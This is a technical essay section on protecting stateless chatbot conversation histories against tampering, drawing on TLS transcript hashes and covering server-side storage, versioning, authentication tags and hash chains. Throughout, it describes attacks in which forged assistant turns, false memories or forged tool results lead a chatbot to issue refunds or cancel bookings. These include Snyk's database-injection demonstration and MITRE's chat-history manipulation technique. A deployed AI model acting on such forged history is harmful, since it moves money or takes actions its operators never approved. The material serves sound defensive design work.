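A similar problem arose in TLS. When a browser connects to a website, the two exchange a series of messages called a handshake, in which they agree on encryption methods and the website proves its identity. An attacker between them can alter these messages, for example by deleting the stronger encryption methods from the browser's list. Both sides therefore need to check that they have the same record of the handshake.

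The IETF, the organisation that publishes internet standards, defines the transcript hash in TLS 1.3 as

Transcript-Hash(M1, M2, ... Mn) = Hash(M1 || M2 || ... || Mn)

The two bars mean the messages are joined end to end. Each message begins with its type and length, so no one can shift text across a boundary without changing the hash. The website signs the hash, and near the end of the handshake each side sends a "Finished" message containing an authentication tag computed from the hash. If a tag doesn't match the receiver's own transcript, the receiver has to end the connection.

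The signature also covers a fixed label that differs between servers and clients. This stops an attacker from reusing a signature for a different purpose. A verdict record needs such a label if the service uses the same key for anything else.

Even with an exact definition, programmers can hash the wrong bytes. DTLS, a variant of TLS for connections that may lose or reorder data, adds header fields that describe how a message was split up for transport. Weine's *DTLS1.3 Incorrect transcript computation* reported that Mozilla's library included these fields in the hash, while another library, wolfSSL, left them out. The standard excludes them. BoringSSL's *Fix transcript hash for DTLS 1.3* records a similar correction to Google's library. Two machines that hash different bytes can't complete a handshake, even without an attacker, so anyone who builds a canonical form for chats should publish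 test conversations with their correct hashes.

In TLS, each side keeps its own transcript, and the two sides use the Finished messages to compare them. A stateless chat service, by contrast, has only the client's copy of the conversation. It can hash that copy, but it needs something from an earlier turn, such as a signed record, to compare the hash with.

Older versions of TLS allowed the two sides to run a new handshake on an open connection, a process called renegotiation. In 2009, researchers found that nothing tied the new handshake to the old one. An attacker could connect to a website and send the beginning of a request. When a victim tried to connect to the same site, the attacker passed the victim's handshake through the open connection. The website processed what looked to the victim like an ordinary first handshake as a renegotiation. It then treated the attacker's opening and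 the victim's data as one stream from one person, so the victim's login cookie could authorise a request the attacker had written.

The fault lay in joining the two handshakes, each of which was intact. Eurostar's chatbot had a similar flaw because it verified only the newest message and accepted the earlier ones without checking them.

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010), published as RFC 5746, fixes this by requiring each new handshake to include the values from the previous handshake's Finished messages. In the attack, the victim's software treats the handshake as a first one and sends an empty value. The website checks this against the value from its handshake with the attacker, detects the mismatch and ends the connection.

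In 2014, Bhargavan and colleagues showed how to get around this fix with the Triple Handshake attack. The attack begins when a victim connects to a malicious server, which secretly opens its own connection to an honest server. The malicious server forwards the random numbers that each side chose and passes on the victim's secret. Both connections then have the same master secret, the value from which TLS derives its encryption keys. Older TLS allowed this because it computed the master secret without including the server's certificate, which proves its identity. The Finished values still differ at this stage because the certificate the victim saw is not the one the honest server sent.

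The victim later reconnects and resumes the session with a shorter handshake that relies on the master secret and contains no certificates. The malicious server forwards this handshake unchanged, and both connections now have identical transcripts and Finished values.

Finally, the honest server starts a renegotiation and asks the victim to log in with a personal certificate. The RFC 5746 check compares the previous Finished values, which match, so the handshake succeeds. The honest server then treats anything the attacker sent beforehand as coming from the victim.

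The attack required the victim to use a personal certificate, which the vast majority of users had never done, according to ImperialViolet's *TLS Triple Handshakes* (2014). The victim's software also had to accept a different server certificate in the middle of a connection, but Bhargavan and colleagues found that most of the programs they tested did so silently. ImperialViolet attributed the flaw to the TLS handshake, which "hashes in too little information, and always has".

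Earlier security proofs had missed the problem, mostly because they left out resumption, renegotiation or both. Chat services have similar features that developers may test separately, such as resuming a conversation, editing a turn and replacing old turns with a summary. Even if a verdict works correctly with each feature alone, it could still fail when a user combines several.

*Transport Layer Security (TLS) Session Hash and Extended Master Secret Extension* (Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2015) fixed this by making the master secret depend on a hash of the handshake messages, including the certificates. Connections to two different servers then have different master secrets, so the attack fails at its first stage. This document, RFC 7627, applied to older versions of TLS. TLS 1.3 forbids renegotiation, and the current standard replaces RFC 7627, according to the RFC Editor's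 *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026).

A chat service would repeat the Triple Handshake mistake if c covered the turns but not the system prompt and tools. Suppose the shop has a live assistant whose refund tool moves money and a test assistant whose refund tool doesn't. A checker might reasonably allow a forced refund call on the test assistant. If the hash covered only the turns, that verdict would also fit the same conversation on the live assistant.

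RFC 7627 acknowledges that its hash stops before the end of the handshake, so it doesn't cover a session ticket, a piece of data that the server may send later to help the client reconnect. It says no attack using this gap was known, but advises careful analysis for any application that stores extra information in the tickets. In a chat service, tool results can also arrive after the check. If the model then looks up the coat order and the result contains a forged approval, the verdict on the customer's message doesn't cover that result. The server needs a new value of c and a new verdict before the model continues.

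## Keeping the conversation on the server

A service that stores the conversation on its server doesn't have to trust the client's copy of the earlier turns. The client sends only the new message and an identifier for the stored conversation. In the refund case, turn 2 stays in the shop's database, so the customer can't send back a different version.

When the customer writes "Fine, please go ahead", the server does the following:

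1. It confirms who the customer is and that the conversation belongs to them.
2. It loads turns 1 and 2 and adds the new message under the user label.
3. It adds the system prompt and tool definitions, and shortens the history if the model can't take it all.
4. It freezes the result as fixed bytes and passes them to the checker.
5. If the verdict is "allow", it passes the same bytes to the model.
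6. It appends the new message and the reply to the stored conversation and sends the reply to the customer.

A service has to shorten an overlong conversation before checking it, because the stored transcript can differ from the context the model sees. OpenAI's API rejects overlong requests by default, but it still has an old setting that drops items from the beginning of the conversation instead. If a service checked the stored conversation and then dropped the oldest turns, the model might never see an early turn saying that a refund needed approval.

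### What OpenAI stores and what developers must resend

OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes two ways to store the conversation history with OpenAI. A developer can continue from an earlier reply by putting its ID in the previous_response_id field, or create a conversation object, which has a permanent ID and holds messages, tool calls and tool outputs. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the API puts the object's stored items before the new input, then adds the new input and output to the object when the reply is complete. A request can't use both methods.

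| | previous_response_id | Conversation object |
|---|---|---|
| How long OpenAI keeps the history | 30 days by default | Until someone deletes it |
| Two requests at once | Each starts its own branch | The API refuses one of them |
| How to branch | Use the same ID again | Copy the object |
| Top-level instructions | Resend every time | Resend every time |

Neither method stores the whole context. The top-level instructions field, where developers can put the system prompt, applies only to the request that contains it, although a developer message in the first input stays in the history. The developer also sets the model, the tools and the tool choice with each request. A verdict therefore still has to cover all of these settings, even if nobody can change the stored turns.

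Storing the history doesn't lower the developer's bill either, since OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens in a chain again with every request. It can save time, though. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes a mode that keeps the connection open and holds the previous state in memory. Early users reported agent workflows up to 40 percent faster. One optimisation was to have some safety classifiers process only the new input.

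Checking only the newest message is less risky when the server stores the history than when the client sends it, because the stored turns are the same ones the classifiers already passed. This suits a classifier that can assess a message by itself, such as one that looks for threats, but not one that needs the earlier turns to interpret the newest one.

OpenAI can also return moderation scores for the input and the output in the same request that generates the reply, so the developer doesn't have to match a separate verdict to the conversation. But the model generates its reply whatever the scores are, so the shop would have to hold back the reply, and any refund call in it, until its software had read the scores. The scores don't cover tool names, descriptions or schemas.

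### What an attacker can still do

Storing old turns doesn't help if the customer can add a forged turn as new input. OpenAI's API accepts new messages with the assistant label, and OpenAI says it presumes the model wrote them. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* also lets a developer start a conversation with up to 20 items, including assistant messages. If the shop's server forwards whatever the browser sends, the customer can include an assistant message approving the refund. The server should accept only plain text from the browser and add the user label itself.

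These features also let the shop write assistant turns, so OpenAI can't assume that its model generated every assistant turn in the stored history. A provider that wants to rely on its own store would have to record whether its model generated each item or the developer supplied it.

If the shop numbers its conversations 1001, 1002 and so on, a customer can also try to reach someone else's conversation by entering the next number. Random 128-bit identifiers are much harder to guess because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even with a billion stored conversations, someone making a million guesses a second for a year would have about a one in ten quadrillion chance of hitting any of them.

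A random identifier can still leak through a log file or a shared link, so the server has to check on every request that the user owns the conversation. When the shop uses a provider's store, it has to do this check itself, because the provider sees the shop's API key and not the customer's login. Some providers offer help, such as the header described in Microsoft's *Create a model response*, which restricts stored data to one end user. Only callers with a special permission may set it.

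An ownership check won't stop someone who has stolen the customer's login. MITRE's *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers with stolen login tokens who delete or edit messages or start new conversations. According to the entry, chat interfaces often load the history only when the user opens them, so an open window may not show what the attacker added. A service that offers no way to edit old turns would limit such an attacker to adding new ones.

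Write access to the database is more dangerous, because it makes the original attack fully possible again. Snyk's *How chat memory manipulation can ruin your AI system* demonstrates this with a car rental chatbot that correctly refused to cancel a booking. A search function elsewhere in the application had a flaw that let visitors run database commands. The tester used this flaw to insert an invented conversation in which the chatbot had agreed to an exception, and the chatbot then cancelled the booking.

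Snyk, a security company, suggests storing a hash of the conversation, but this reveals tampering only if the hash depends on a secret key or the shop keeps a copy elsewhere. The search function didn't need write access to the table of chat messages, and removing that access would have been a simpler way to stop this particular attack.

### When two requests meet

Suppose a manager has approved the refund and the customer, on a slow connection, presses "Send" twice. Each request loads a conversation in which the shop has not yet paid the refund. Both requests pass the check, the model calls the refund tool twice, and the shop pays 480 euros instead of 240. This happens even though nobody has forged anything and each verdict was right for the conversation the checker read.

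OpenAI prevents this for conversation objects by locking them. *Parallel Response calls to the same Conversation*, a thread on the company's developer forum, explains that an object can handle only one request at a time. A developer who sends another before the first finishes gets an error and has to try again.

Locks have their own problems. In *Conversation_locked error in Responses API*, a developer's program triggered the error by sending a tool result before the previous reply's stream had closed. In *Conversation Locked even when there is no other process actually working*, another developer reports the same error with parallel requests switched off. A lock also blocks the customer while the model is working, which can be minutes for an agent.

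Using previous_response_id provides no lock, and the application has to remember which reply came last. *How to handling Parallel Response Branches with the OpenAI Responses API* (2026), a question from the same forum, describes a chatbot that must answer every message immediately and overwrites the stored ID after each reply. If a customer sends two messages in quick succession, both replies continue from the same earlier point. The application keeps the ID of whichever reply finishes last, and the other exchange disappears from the history, even if it contained a refusal or a payment.

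### Numbered versions

The stored conversation can also change between the check and the reply. This happens easily if the checker and the model run as separate services and each looks up the conversation by its identifier. The verdict then applies to an identifier, such as "conversation 58f2", and a compaction job, an administrator or a compromised plugin could change the contents stored under it before the model reads them.

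The remedy is to save every change as a new numbered version and never overwrite an old one. The verdict is recorded with the number of the version that the checker read, and the model may generate only from that version. The table shows what happens if another program alters turn 2 just after the check.

| Event | Server always loads the latest turns | Server uses numbered versions |
|---|---|---|
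| The checker reads the conversation | The refund needs approval | Version 3: the refund needs approval |
| Another program changes turn 2 | It overwrites the old text | It creates version 4 and leaves version 3 alone |
| The model reads the conversation | The refund has approval | Version 3: the refund needs approval |
| The server tries to save the reply | It saves the reply | It refuses, because version 3 is no longer the latest |

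The last row depends on the server adding version n + 1 only if the latest saved version is still n. The database has to compare and write in one indivisible step, which most databases can do. Otherwise, two requests could both pass the comparison before either writes.

The same rule prevents the double refund, as long as the server saves the tool call before running the tool. Both requests start from version 3 and produce a refund call. The server saves one call as version 4 and pays the refund. It rejects the other and retries that request from version 4, where the model can see the first refund call. The refund tool should also refuse a repeated payment for the same order, in case the server crashes after paying and tries again.

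This wastes some work compared with a lock, because the server throws away a reply the model has already generated. For a long and expensive agent run, a lock may be cheaper. But a lock stops only programs that check for it, and an administrator's script may not.

Someone with full access to the database could still change the text of version 3. If they do so after the check, the hash c in the verdict record no longer matches the text, and the server rejects the verdict. If they do so before the check, the checker reads the altered text, and the version number doesn't reveal the change.

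Each OpenAI reply ID refers to one point in a conversation, so it already works much like a version number, whereas a conversation object's ID stays the same as the conversation grows. A developer who wants to attach a verdict to stored history should therefore use the reply ID, together with a hash of the instructions, tools and other settings. The conditional saving rule should also apply to the application's own record of the latest reply.

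### What storage costs

In 2025, Microsoft's researchers recommended server-side history but thought the cost of storing every chat might limit it. A rough calculation suggests that this isn't a serious obstacle for text. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, each with 20 messages of 1,000 bytes, and keeps them for 30 days in three copies:

10,000,000 × 20 × 1,000 bytes = 200 GB a day

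200 GB × 30 days × 3 copies = 18,000 GB, or 18 TB

At an assumed price of 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, storing 300 million conversations would cost 360 dollars a month. Fast database storage might cost ten times as much, which is still little for a service of that size.

Attachments and agents increase the storage needed. If one conversation in ten includes a 2 MB photo, the photos add 2 TB a day, ten times as much as the text. A coding agent that collects 200 tool results of 10,000 bytes each produces 2 MB per session, a hundred times as much as the chat. Under the same assumptions, ten million such sessions a day would need 1,800 TB of storage, which would cost 36,000 dollars a month.

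Keeping every version of a conversation needn't take much extra storage. The server can save each message once and store each version as a list of references to messages. If it instead saved a full copy after every message, a 20-message conversation would take up as much space as 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 messages.

The engineering is probably the larger expense. Somebody has to run the database, keep it available, restrict access to it and delete data on time. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing models' hidden reasoning on the server, but says this would make the API significantly more complex.

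An outage can also damage the history. During one ChatGPT incident, OpenAI warned that some conversation turns might not be saved. If the shop's server lost turn 2, the model would read a request for a refund followed directly by "Fine, please go ahead". The server should confirm that it has saved a reply before it accepts the next message.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

Stored conversations can leak, and courts can demand them. OpenAI promises to remove deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". Immutable versions make deletion harder because the same message may appear in many versions. A service can encrypt each conversation with a separate key and destroy that key when the user deletes the conversation. To delete a single message, the service can erase the message's text and create a new version of the conversation without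 it. The new version then needs a new verdict.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. The provider therefore can't keep ordinary server-side history for them. OpenAI treats the storage setting as off for these customers, even if a request turns it on. Its Conversation objects aren't eligible for zero retention and may store data anyway, so developers who need zero retention have to avoid them. Parallel, another API provider, disables chained replies for zero-retention accounts.

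Customers without such a contract can also turn off storage of replies, but by default OpenAI still keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and replies.

The shop can still store the conversation in its own database and send the provider the full context each time. This protects the shop against its customers but gives the provider no evidence about the earlier turns.

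Zero retention also makes it harder to notice misuse that develops over many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately, and that some serious risks may become visible only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic has since announced an alternative in which eligible customers store the data themselves or with certain cloud companies.

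OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, leaves the data on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with keys the customer controls, and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. A provider that built contexts from such storage would have to verify what it read back, because the customer could alter a stored conversation or replace it with an older, genuine copy.

### Moving and branching conversations

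An identifier from one provider doesn't work with another. A shop that switches providers has to export the turns and send them to the new one, which can't tell whether any model wrote the assistant's side. The shop should keep its own copy even if it doesn't switch, since OpenAI stores replies for only 30 days by default.

Providers also handle previous_response_id differently. Aleph Alpha's *Multi-Turn Conversations* says developers don't need to resend the system prompt when they chain replies with this field. If a developer used to this switched to OpenAI's API and put the prompt in the top-level instructions, the prompt would disappear after the first turn. The conversation would continue normally, but without the rule that large refunds need approval.

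Branching means continuing one conversation in two directions, for example when a user wants to compare two answers. This is simple with numbered versions. The two new versions have the same parent, and each needs its own verdict. Copying a conversation is riskier because the copy can be incomplete. A sample script in the forum thread on parallel calls copies only items of type "message", so it leaves out tool calls and their results. If the shop used this script after a refund, the copy could lack the record of the payment.

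Even a perfect copy of the conversation can't undo what happened outside it. If the assistant pays the refund in one branch, the money is gone in both branches, but the other branch doesn't show the payment. The refund tool has to check the shop's payment records rather than the transcript.

### The case for stateless services

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains why Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, resent the full conversation history with each request in January 2026. This kept requests stateless, which was simpler for the provider and worked for customers with zero-retention contracts. Codex could also work with any service that offered the same API, which is much harder if the history is stored in one company's database.

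Resending the whole conversation with each request increases traffic. An agent that makes 200 requests and adds 10,000 bytes each time sends about 201 MB, compared with 2 MB if it sends only what is new. But Bolin notes that running the model generally costs far more than the network traffic. The provider can also reuse earlier computation when the beginning of the context is identical, so the model's work grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than with its square.

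By April, Codex had moved most of its API traffic to the open-connection mode that Yu and Nathan describe. According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode*, this mode keeps recent state only in memory, so it is compatible with zero retention. Requests in the same lane, a named queue within the connection, run one at a time. Because the client sends only new items, the design provides most of the protection of stored history while the connection lasts, without a permanent store.

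The memory can disappear at any time, for instance when the connection drops. If OpenAI hasn't stored the reply, the next request fails with an error. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes the same behaviour. Refusing the request is safer than continuing from the wrong point, but OpenAI suggests recovering by starting a new chain and sending the full history again, so the server then relies on the client's copy of the earlier turns.

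## Signing the history that the client carries

A server can let the client store the conversation and still detect changes to it. The server sends an authentication tag with each reply, and the client returns the tag with the history. Microsoft suggested this in 2025 as an alternative to storing every chat on the server.

In the refund case, the customer's browser holds turns 1 and 2 and a tag, while the shop's server holds only a secret key. When the customer writes "Fine, please go ahead", the following happens:

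1. The browser sends turns 1 and 2, the tag and the new message.
2. The server recomputes the tag from turns 1 and 2, and stops if the result differs.
3. It adds the new message under the user label, along with the system prompt and tool definitions, and passes the finished context to the checker.
4. If the verdict is "allow", the model writes turn 4.
5. The server computes a new tag over all four turns and returns it with the reply.

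Unlike a verdict record, the tag provides evidence of what the assistant wrote. The server has to verify the tag before running the safety check, because the checker would probably allow a forged turn 2.

The server must also never tag a history it hasn't verified. Suppose a request arrives with a forged turn 2 and no tag, and the server treats it as a new conversation. If the server answers and then tags everything, the forged turn now has a valid tag. A request without a tag should therefore contain only a new message, unless the server marks the earlier turns as unverified.

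Many services display the reply while the model is still writing it, but the server can't compute the tag until the reply is complete. If the connection drops before the client receives the new tag, the client has to continue from the previous one. Any tool call made after that previous tag is missing from the history, which is another reason for the refund tool to check the shop's payment records.

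### Why separate tags don't protect a conversation

A simpler design tags each message separately, with tag = MAC(k, role, text). The server can then tag a reply without rereading the conversation, and the client can drop old turns when the conversation gets long. But these tags protect only individual messages.

Suppose the customer has also returned a 15-euro scarf, and the assistant answered, "Your refund is approved." That message has a valid tag and doesn't mention the scarf. The customer can replace turn 2 of the coat conversation with it, and every tag still verifies. If both refunds came up in the same conversation, swapping the assistant's two answers has the same effect. The customer can also leave out turn 2, which removes the only mention of a manager.

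The customer could also do this without the scarf, by asking the assistant in a separate chat to draft a sample refund confirmation and then moving the draft into the coat conversation. With separate tags, anyone who can get the model to write a sentence can use that sentence as a forged turn.

The server can make this harder by also including a conversation ID, a position and an account in each tag. The ID must be the same in every message, and the server must choose it so that the customer can't give two conversations the same ID. Positions must run 1, 2, 3 without gaps, and the account must match the customer's login. The table shows which moves each field catches, and which ones a single tag catches if it covers all the turns but none of these fields. It assumes that a copied reply had the same position in its original conversation.

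| What the customer does | Conversation ID | Position | Account | All three fields | One tag on all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out turn 2 | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Swaps two of the assistant's replies | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Copies a reply from their own scarf conversation | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Copies a reply from another customer's conversation | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
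| Mixes turns from two branches of one conversation | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Presents another customer's entire conversation | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Cuts off the latest turns | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A customer can also mix messages from two branches of a conversation. Suppose that after turn 2 of the coat conversation, the customer asks about the scarf, and the assistant replies in turn 4, "Your refund is approved." The customer then goes back to turn 2 and asks whether the coat refund has gone through, and the assistant says it hasn't. If the customer combines the question about the coat with the answer about the scarf, the assistant appears to confirm the coat refund. Both messages have the right account, conversation and position. A stateless server can't stop the customer from going back, because it keeps no record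 of its earlier answer. But if each tag covers the whole history, the server can detect the mix, because it never issued a tag for that combination of turns.

The best choice is therefore one tag over everything:

tag = MAC(k, account, conversation ID, turn 1, turn 2, ... turn n)

This catches every move in the table except cutting off the latest turns, because a shorter history that the server once tagged still has a valid tag. A later section covers that problem.

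A whole-history tag is less flexible. The client can't shorten the conversation on its own, so the server has to write any summary and tag the new version. Changing a single character also invalidates the entire history, and the tag doesn't show where the change is.

Encrypted messaging services have had the same problem with separate tags. Facebook introduced message franking, which lets users report abusive messages that the platform can't read. The platform tags each message in encrypted form and can later verify that a reported message is genuine. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) points out that a user can leave messages out of a report undetected. A harmless reply to one message may then look like mockery of another. Timestamps don't solve this, because someone may have sent a message before receiving the one that appears just above it.

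One solution adds counters to each tag, recording how many messages each person has sent and received. A moderator can then see the order of the reported messages and how many are missing. The tags also need a conversation ID if the platform uses one key for many conversations.

Namavari and Ristenpart also describe a version in which the clients store the counters. A client has to return its latest tag with each new message, so it can't skip ahead, but it can reuse an old tag. The scheme relies on the other person in the conversation to report the duplicate. A chatbot conversation has no other person to do this, and the server can't detect the duplicate because it keeps no record of earlier messages.

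*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a related design on logs of ten entries. Each tag covered the entry, its sequence number and the previous tag. The design caught all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries. But every deletion removed an entry from the middle of the log, so the test doesn't show whether the design would catch someone cutting entries off the end.

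### What a valid tag proves about a turn

A valid tag can prove that the model produced an assistant turn, or that someone using the customer's account submitted a user turn, but not that either turn is true or safe. Giovanny and colleagues state this as a formal result called "Integrity is not truth". If the customer types "A manager approved this yesterday", the server will correctly tag the claim as the customer's message. If the assistant wrongly announces an approval, the server will tag that too.

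Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested tagging on an agent that keeps memories from earlier conversations. When an attacker inserted false memories directly into the database, tagging cut the attack's success rate from 93–100 percent to zero. It did nothing against false memories that a legitimate user added through normal use, because these received valid tags. Sharma used a second defence for these, in which the model answers several times from random samples of its memories and the majority verdict decides. With one false memory added to 20 ordinary ones, this reduced the success rate to 8 percent.

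The tag also has to cover every kind of content that the client could forge. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that false content that arrived as tool output bypassed a system that signed only memory records. Strands Agents warns that a forged tool result can misrepresent what the tool returned. In the shop, a forged result from the manager-approval lookup would help the customer as much as a forged turn 2, so the server that ran the tool should include the result in the tag.

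Who should sign the history depends on who might tamper with it. A shop can tag histories with its own key to guard against its customers, but a model provider that also wants to guard against the shop needs a separate key. The provider's tag can cover a label marking each assistant turn as "supplied by the developer" or "generated by the model", so the checker can treat the two differently.

*Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications* (2023), an early proposal, has the user and the model's side each sign their own messages, so the application between them can't alter a message unnoticed. A language model can't compute signatures, so a separate interface called Shield does it. Users would need their own signing keys, however, and a shop's customers rarely have them. Usually the shop tags the customer's message because the customer is logged in, which is weaker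 evidence that the customer wrote it than a signature would be.

AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI web applications, already uses tags more narrowly, to protect approvals of tool calls. In its standard chat design, the server keeps nothing between requests, so a client could invent a person's approval for a tool that requires it. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* explains how a developer can set a secret key that the server uses to tag each approval request. The tag covers the tool's name and the call's ID and arguments, so changing a refund from 240 to 500 euros invalidates the approval. The documentation doesn't mention the conversation or the account among the covered fields.

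The server tags only its request for approval, and the client sends the answer. The tag proves that the server asked for approval of this exact call, but it doesn't prove who answered. This is fine if the person using the application is the one who should decide. In the shop, the customer's browser could send the approval that should come from the manager, unless a rule on the server also blocked the refund.

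### Secret keys or public keys

A secret-key tag is enough for a service that verifies only its own histories. But if the shop hires another company to run the safety checker, giving that company the key would also let it forge histories. A public-key signature avoids this because the checker needs only the public key.

An auditor or a court may also need to verify a conversation. In *VCT*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) note that a US criminal case has already cited a defendant's ChatGPT queries, although screenshots and exported chats are easy to alter. In their design, the user and the server both sign one hash that covers all of the user's conversations, instead of signing each turn, so neither can later deny the record.

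The same property can harm the user. Someone who steals a signed conversation about an illness can prove to anyone that it is genuine. If the conversation has a secret-key tag instead, an outsider can't verify the stolen text. A service that doesn't need outside verification should therefore prefer secret-key tags for privacy as well as speed.

Public keys also have to reach the verifier safely. If a relay delivers the provider's public key, the relay can substitute its own key and sign altered replies. *Rewriting the Response Path* describes two ways to avoid this. The user's software can fetch the key from the provider's website over a direct encrypted connection, or the key can be included with the software. The software should also record that this provider signs its replies, so that it rejects any reply whose signature a relay has removed.

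That design signs the tool calls but not the ordinary text, so it doesn't protect a whole chat history. A relay could still change turn 2 from "needs approval" to "approved". Its designers left the text out because relays often reformat it, and in their tests a signature that included the text failed on every reformatted reply. Signing a whole history that passes through a relay therefore requires either a relay that leaves the text unchanged or a canonical form that stays the same when the relay makes harmless changes.

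### Changing keys and dealing with a leak

Services replace their keys regularly to limit the damage from an undetected leak. If the server simply switches to a new key, the tag on every open conversation becomes invalid. AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* lists a key change among the reasons the toolkit may reject a genuine approval. In Sharma's system, changing the key invalidates all earlier memories.

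To avoid this, the server can put a key number in each tag and keep old keys for a while, only for verification. Suppose the shop changes its key every month and accepts conversations for up to 90 days. It needs one key for making tags and about three more for verifying old tags. When a customer returns to a two-month-old conversation, the server verifies the history with the old key and tags the next version with the new one. After 90 days, the server can no longer verify the history and has to treat it like any other text from the client.

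If the secret key is known to have leaked, the server has to stop accepting it immediately, even though honest customers lose their tags too. Whoever has the key can forge any history for any customer, with any date, and the server can't distinguish the forged tags from honest ones. Giovanny and colleagues tested a comparable failure in which the attacker could replace the stored hash after changing the history, and their system detected none of the 20 altered sessions.

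Sharma advises keeping the key in a secrets manager or a hardware security module, never in the application's code. A hardware module computes tags without releasing the key, so an intruder on the server could request tags while they had access but couldn't take the key. Protecting the key matters for a stateless service because any of its machines may handle the next request, so they all need to use the same key. The AI SDK instructions, for instance, call for the same secret on every server instance.

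Public-key signatures reduce the risk of a key leak, because machines that only verify signatures don't need the private key. Old public keys can also stay available for audits without risk. But if the private key leaks, an auditor still can't trust an old date in a signed record unless someone else recorded the signature before the leak.

### Size and speed

The table shows how much the tags or signatures would add to a conversation of 40 messages with 1,000 bytes each, or 40,000 bytes of text. Ed25519 is a modern signature method, and RSA-3072 is an older one.

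| Method | Size | One for the whole history | One for each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-key tag based on SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 0.08% | 3.2% |
| Ed25519 signature | 64 bytes | 0.16% | 6.4% |
| RSA-3072 signature | 384 bytes | 0.96% | 38.4% |

Real systems also send key numbers, IDs and other fields. The signed envelope in *Rewriting the Response Path* is 373 bytes. Xing and colleagues report 0.9 percent extra storage for 21 KB of text, or about 190 bytes.

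With a whole-history tag, the server processes the old turns once to verify them and again to make the new tag. Over 20 exchanges of two messages each, this adds up to

(0 + 2) + (2 + 4) + ... + (38 + 40) = 800 message readings, or 800,000 bytes

At an assumed 500 MB per second, that takes 1.6 milliseconds for the entire conversation. For a coding agent that makes 200 requests and adds 10,000 bytes each time, the total is 400 MB, which takes 0.8 seconds, or 4 milliseconds per request. Linking the turns by hash can avoid much of this repeated work, but even without those links, it takes little time compared with running the model.

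Public-key signatures take longer, but not enough for a customer to notice. *Rewriting the Response Path* measured 57 microseconds for an Ed25519 signature, 56 times faster than RSA-3072. The full system it describes, including encryption, added about 3 milliseconds to model calls that typically took 17.8 seconds.

Giovanny and colleagues measured much larger delays with their system, typically 460 milliseconds per turn on one model and 3.3 seconds on another. This was more than twice the 5 percent increase they had set as a limit. But they say the hashing itself takes only microseconds, so most of the delay must have come from elsewhere, probably from changes in how quickly the model services responded.

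### Models that people run themselves

A business can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on its own servers. It can use history tags like any other service, because its customers can't change the software on those servers. But the business, or anyone else who runs such a model, can delete the verification step.

Microsoft's researchers therefore suggested building the check into the model itself. They didn't offer a design, and there are several obstacles to making one.

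The model would have to use public-key signatures, because anyone could extract a secret key from the downloaded files. It would also have to verify them exactly, even though neural networks normally work with approximate numbers. The user could easily remove a conventional verification program added to the model, so the check would have to be entangled enough with the model's abilities that removing it also ruined the model, and it would have to survive further training by the user.

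Even if nobody could remove the check, it would still be unclear who should sign the model's new replies. If the private key is on the user's computer, the user can sign forged replies with it. If a company holds the key, the user has to contact that company after every turn, and the company needs a way to confirm that the model wrote the reply. Protected hardware could hold the key and run the model, but then the protection would depend on the hardware, and the model must not be able to run anywhere else.

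Such a model would also reject developer-written example replies and conversations imported from other models, unless someone signed those too. Developers could avoid these restrictions by choosing another open-weight model without the check.

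## Linking the turns by hash

A whole-history tag treats the conversation as a single block. A hash chain builds up a fingerprint one turn at a time, so each turn's hash also depends on everything before it. The chain starts with the parts of the context that come before the conversation:

h_0 = H(system prompt, tools, settings)

h_i = H(h_(i-1), role, length, content)

As before, H is a hash function, and including the length prevents anyone from moving text between turns unnoticed. The latest value, called the chain head, stands for the whole transcript up to that turn, so it can serve as c in a verdict record.

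The table shows the chain for the refund conversation before and after someone changes turn 2 to report that the refund was approved. The hashes are again invented and shortened.

| Value | Computed from | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 | System prompt, tools and settings | 4b19 | 4b19 |
| h_1 | h_0 and turn 1 | c6d2 | c6d2 |
| h_2 | h_1 and turn 2 | 08af | f731 |
| h_3 | h_2 and turn 3 | 9e55 | 2d80 |

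Turn 3 is "Fine, please go ahead" in both versions, but h_3 differs because it depends on h_2. Comparing the two heads detects the change, and comparing the earlier values shows that it begins at turn 2. A whole-history tag can't show where a change begins.

A change to h_0 changes every later value. If the developer adds a tool or forces a tool call halfway through a conversation, the server has to recompute the whole chain. A service whose settings change often could instead start the chain with the conversation ID and compute c = H(system prompt, tools, settings, h_n) for each verdict. The turns' hashes then stay the same when the settings change, and the verdict still covers the settings.

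### The cost of adding and checking turns

A server that already has h_39 needs only the new message to compute h_40. If it keeps the transcript in its own memory, it reads and hashes each message once, which makes 40 readings for a 40-message conversation. A stateless server also has to check the turns the client sends back, which adds 380 readings over 20 exchanges. Its total is 420, a little over half of the 800 that a whole-history tag requires.

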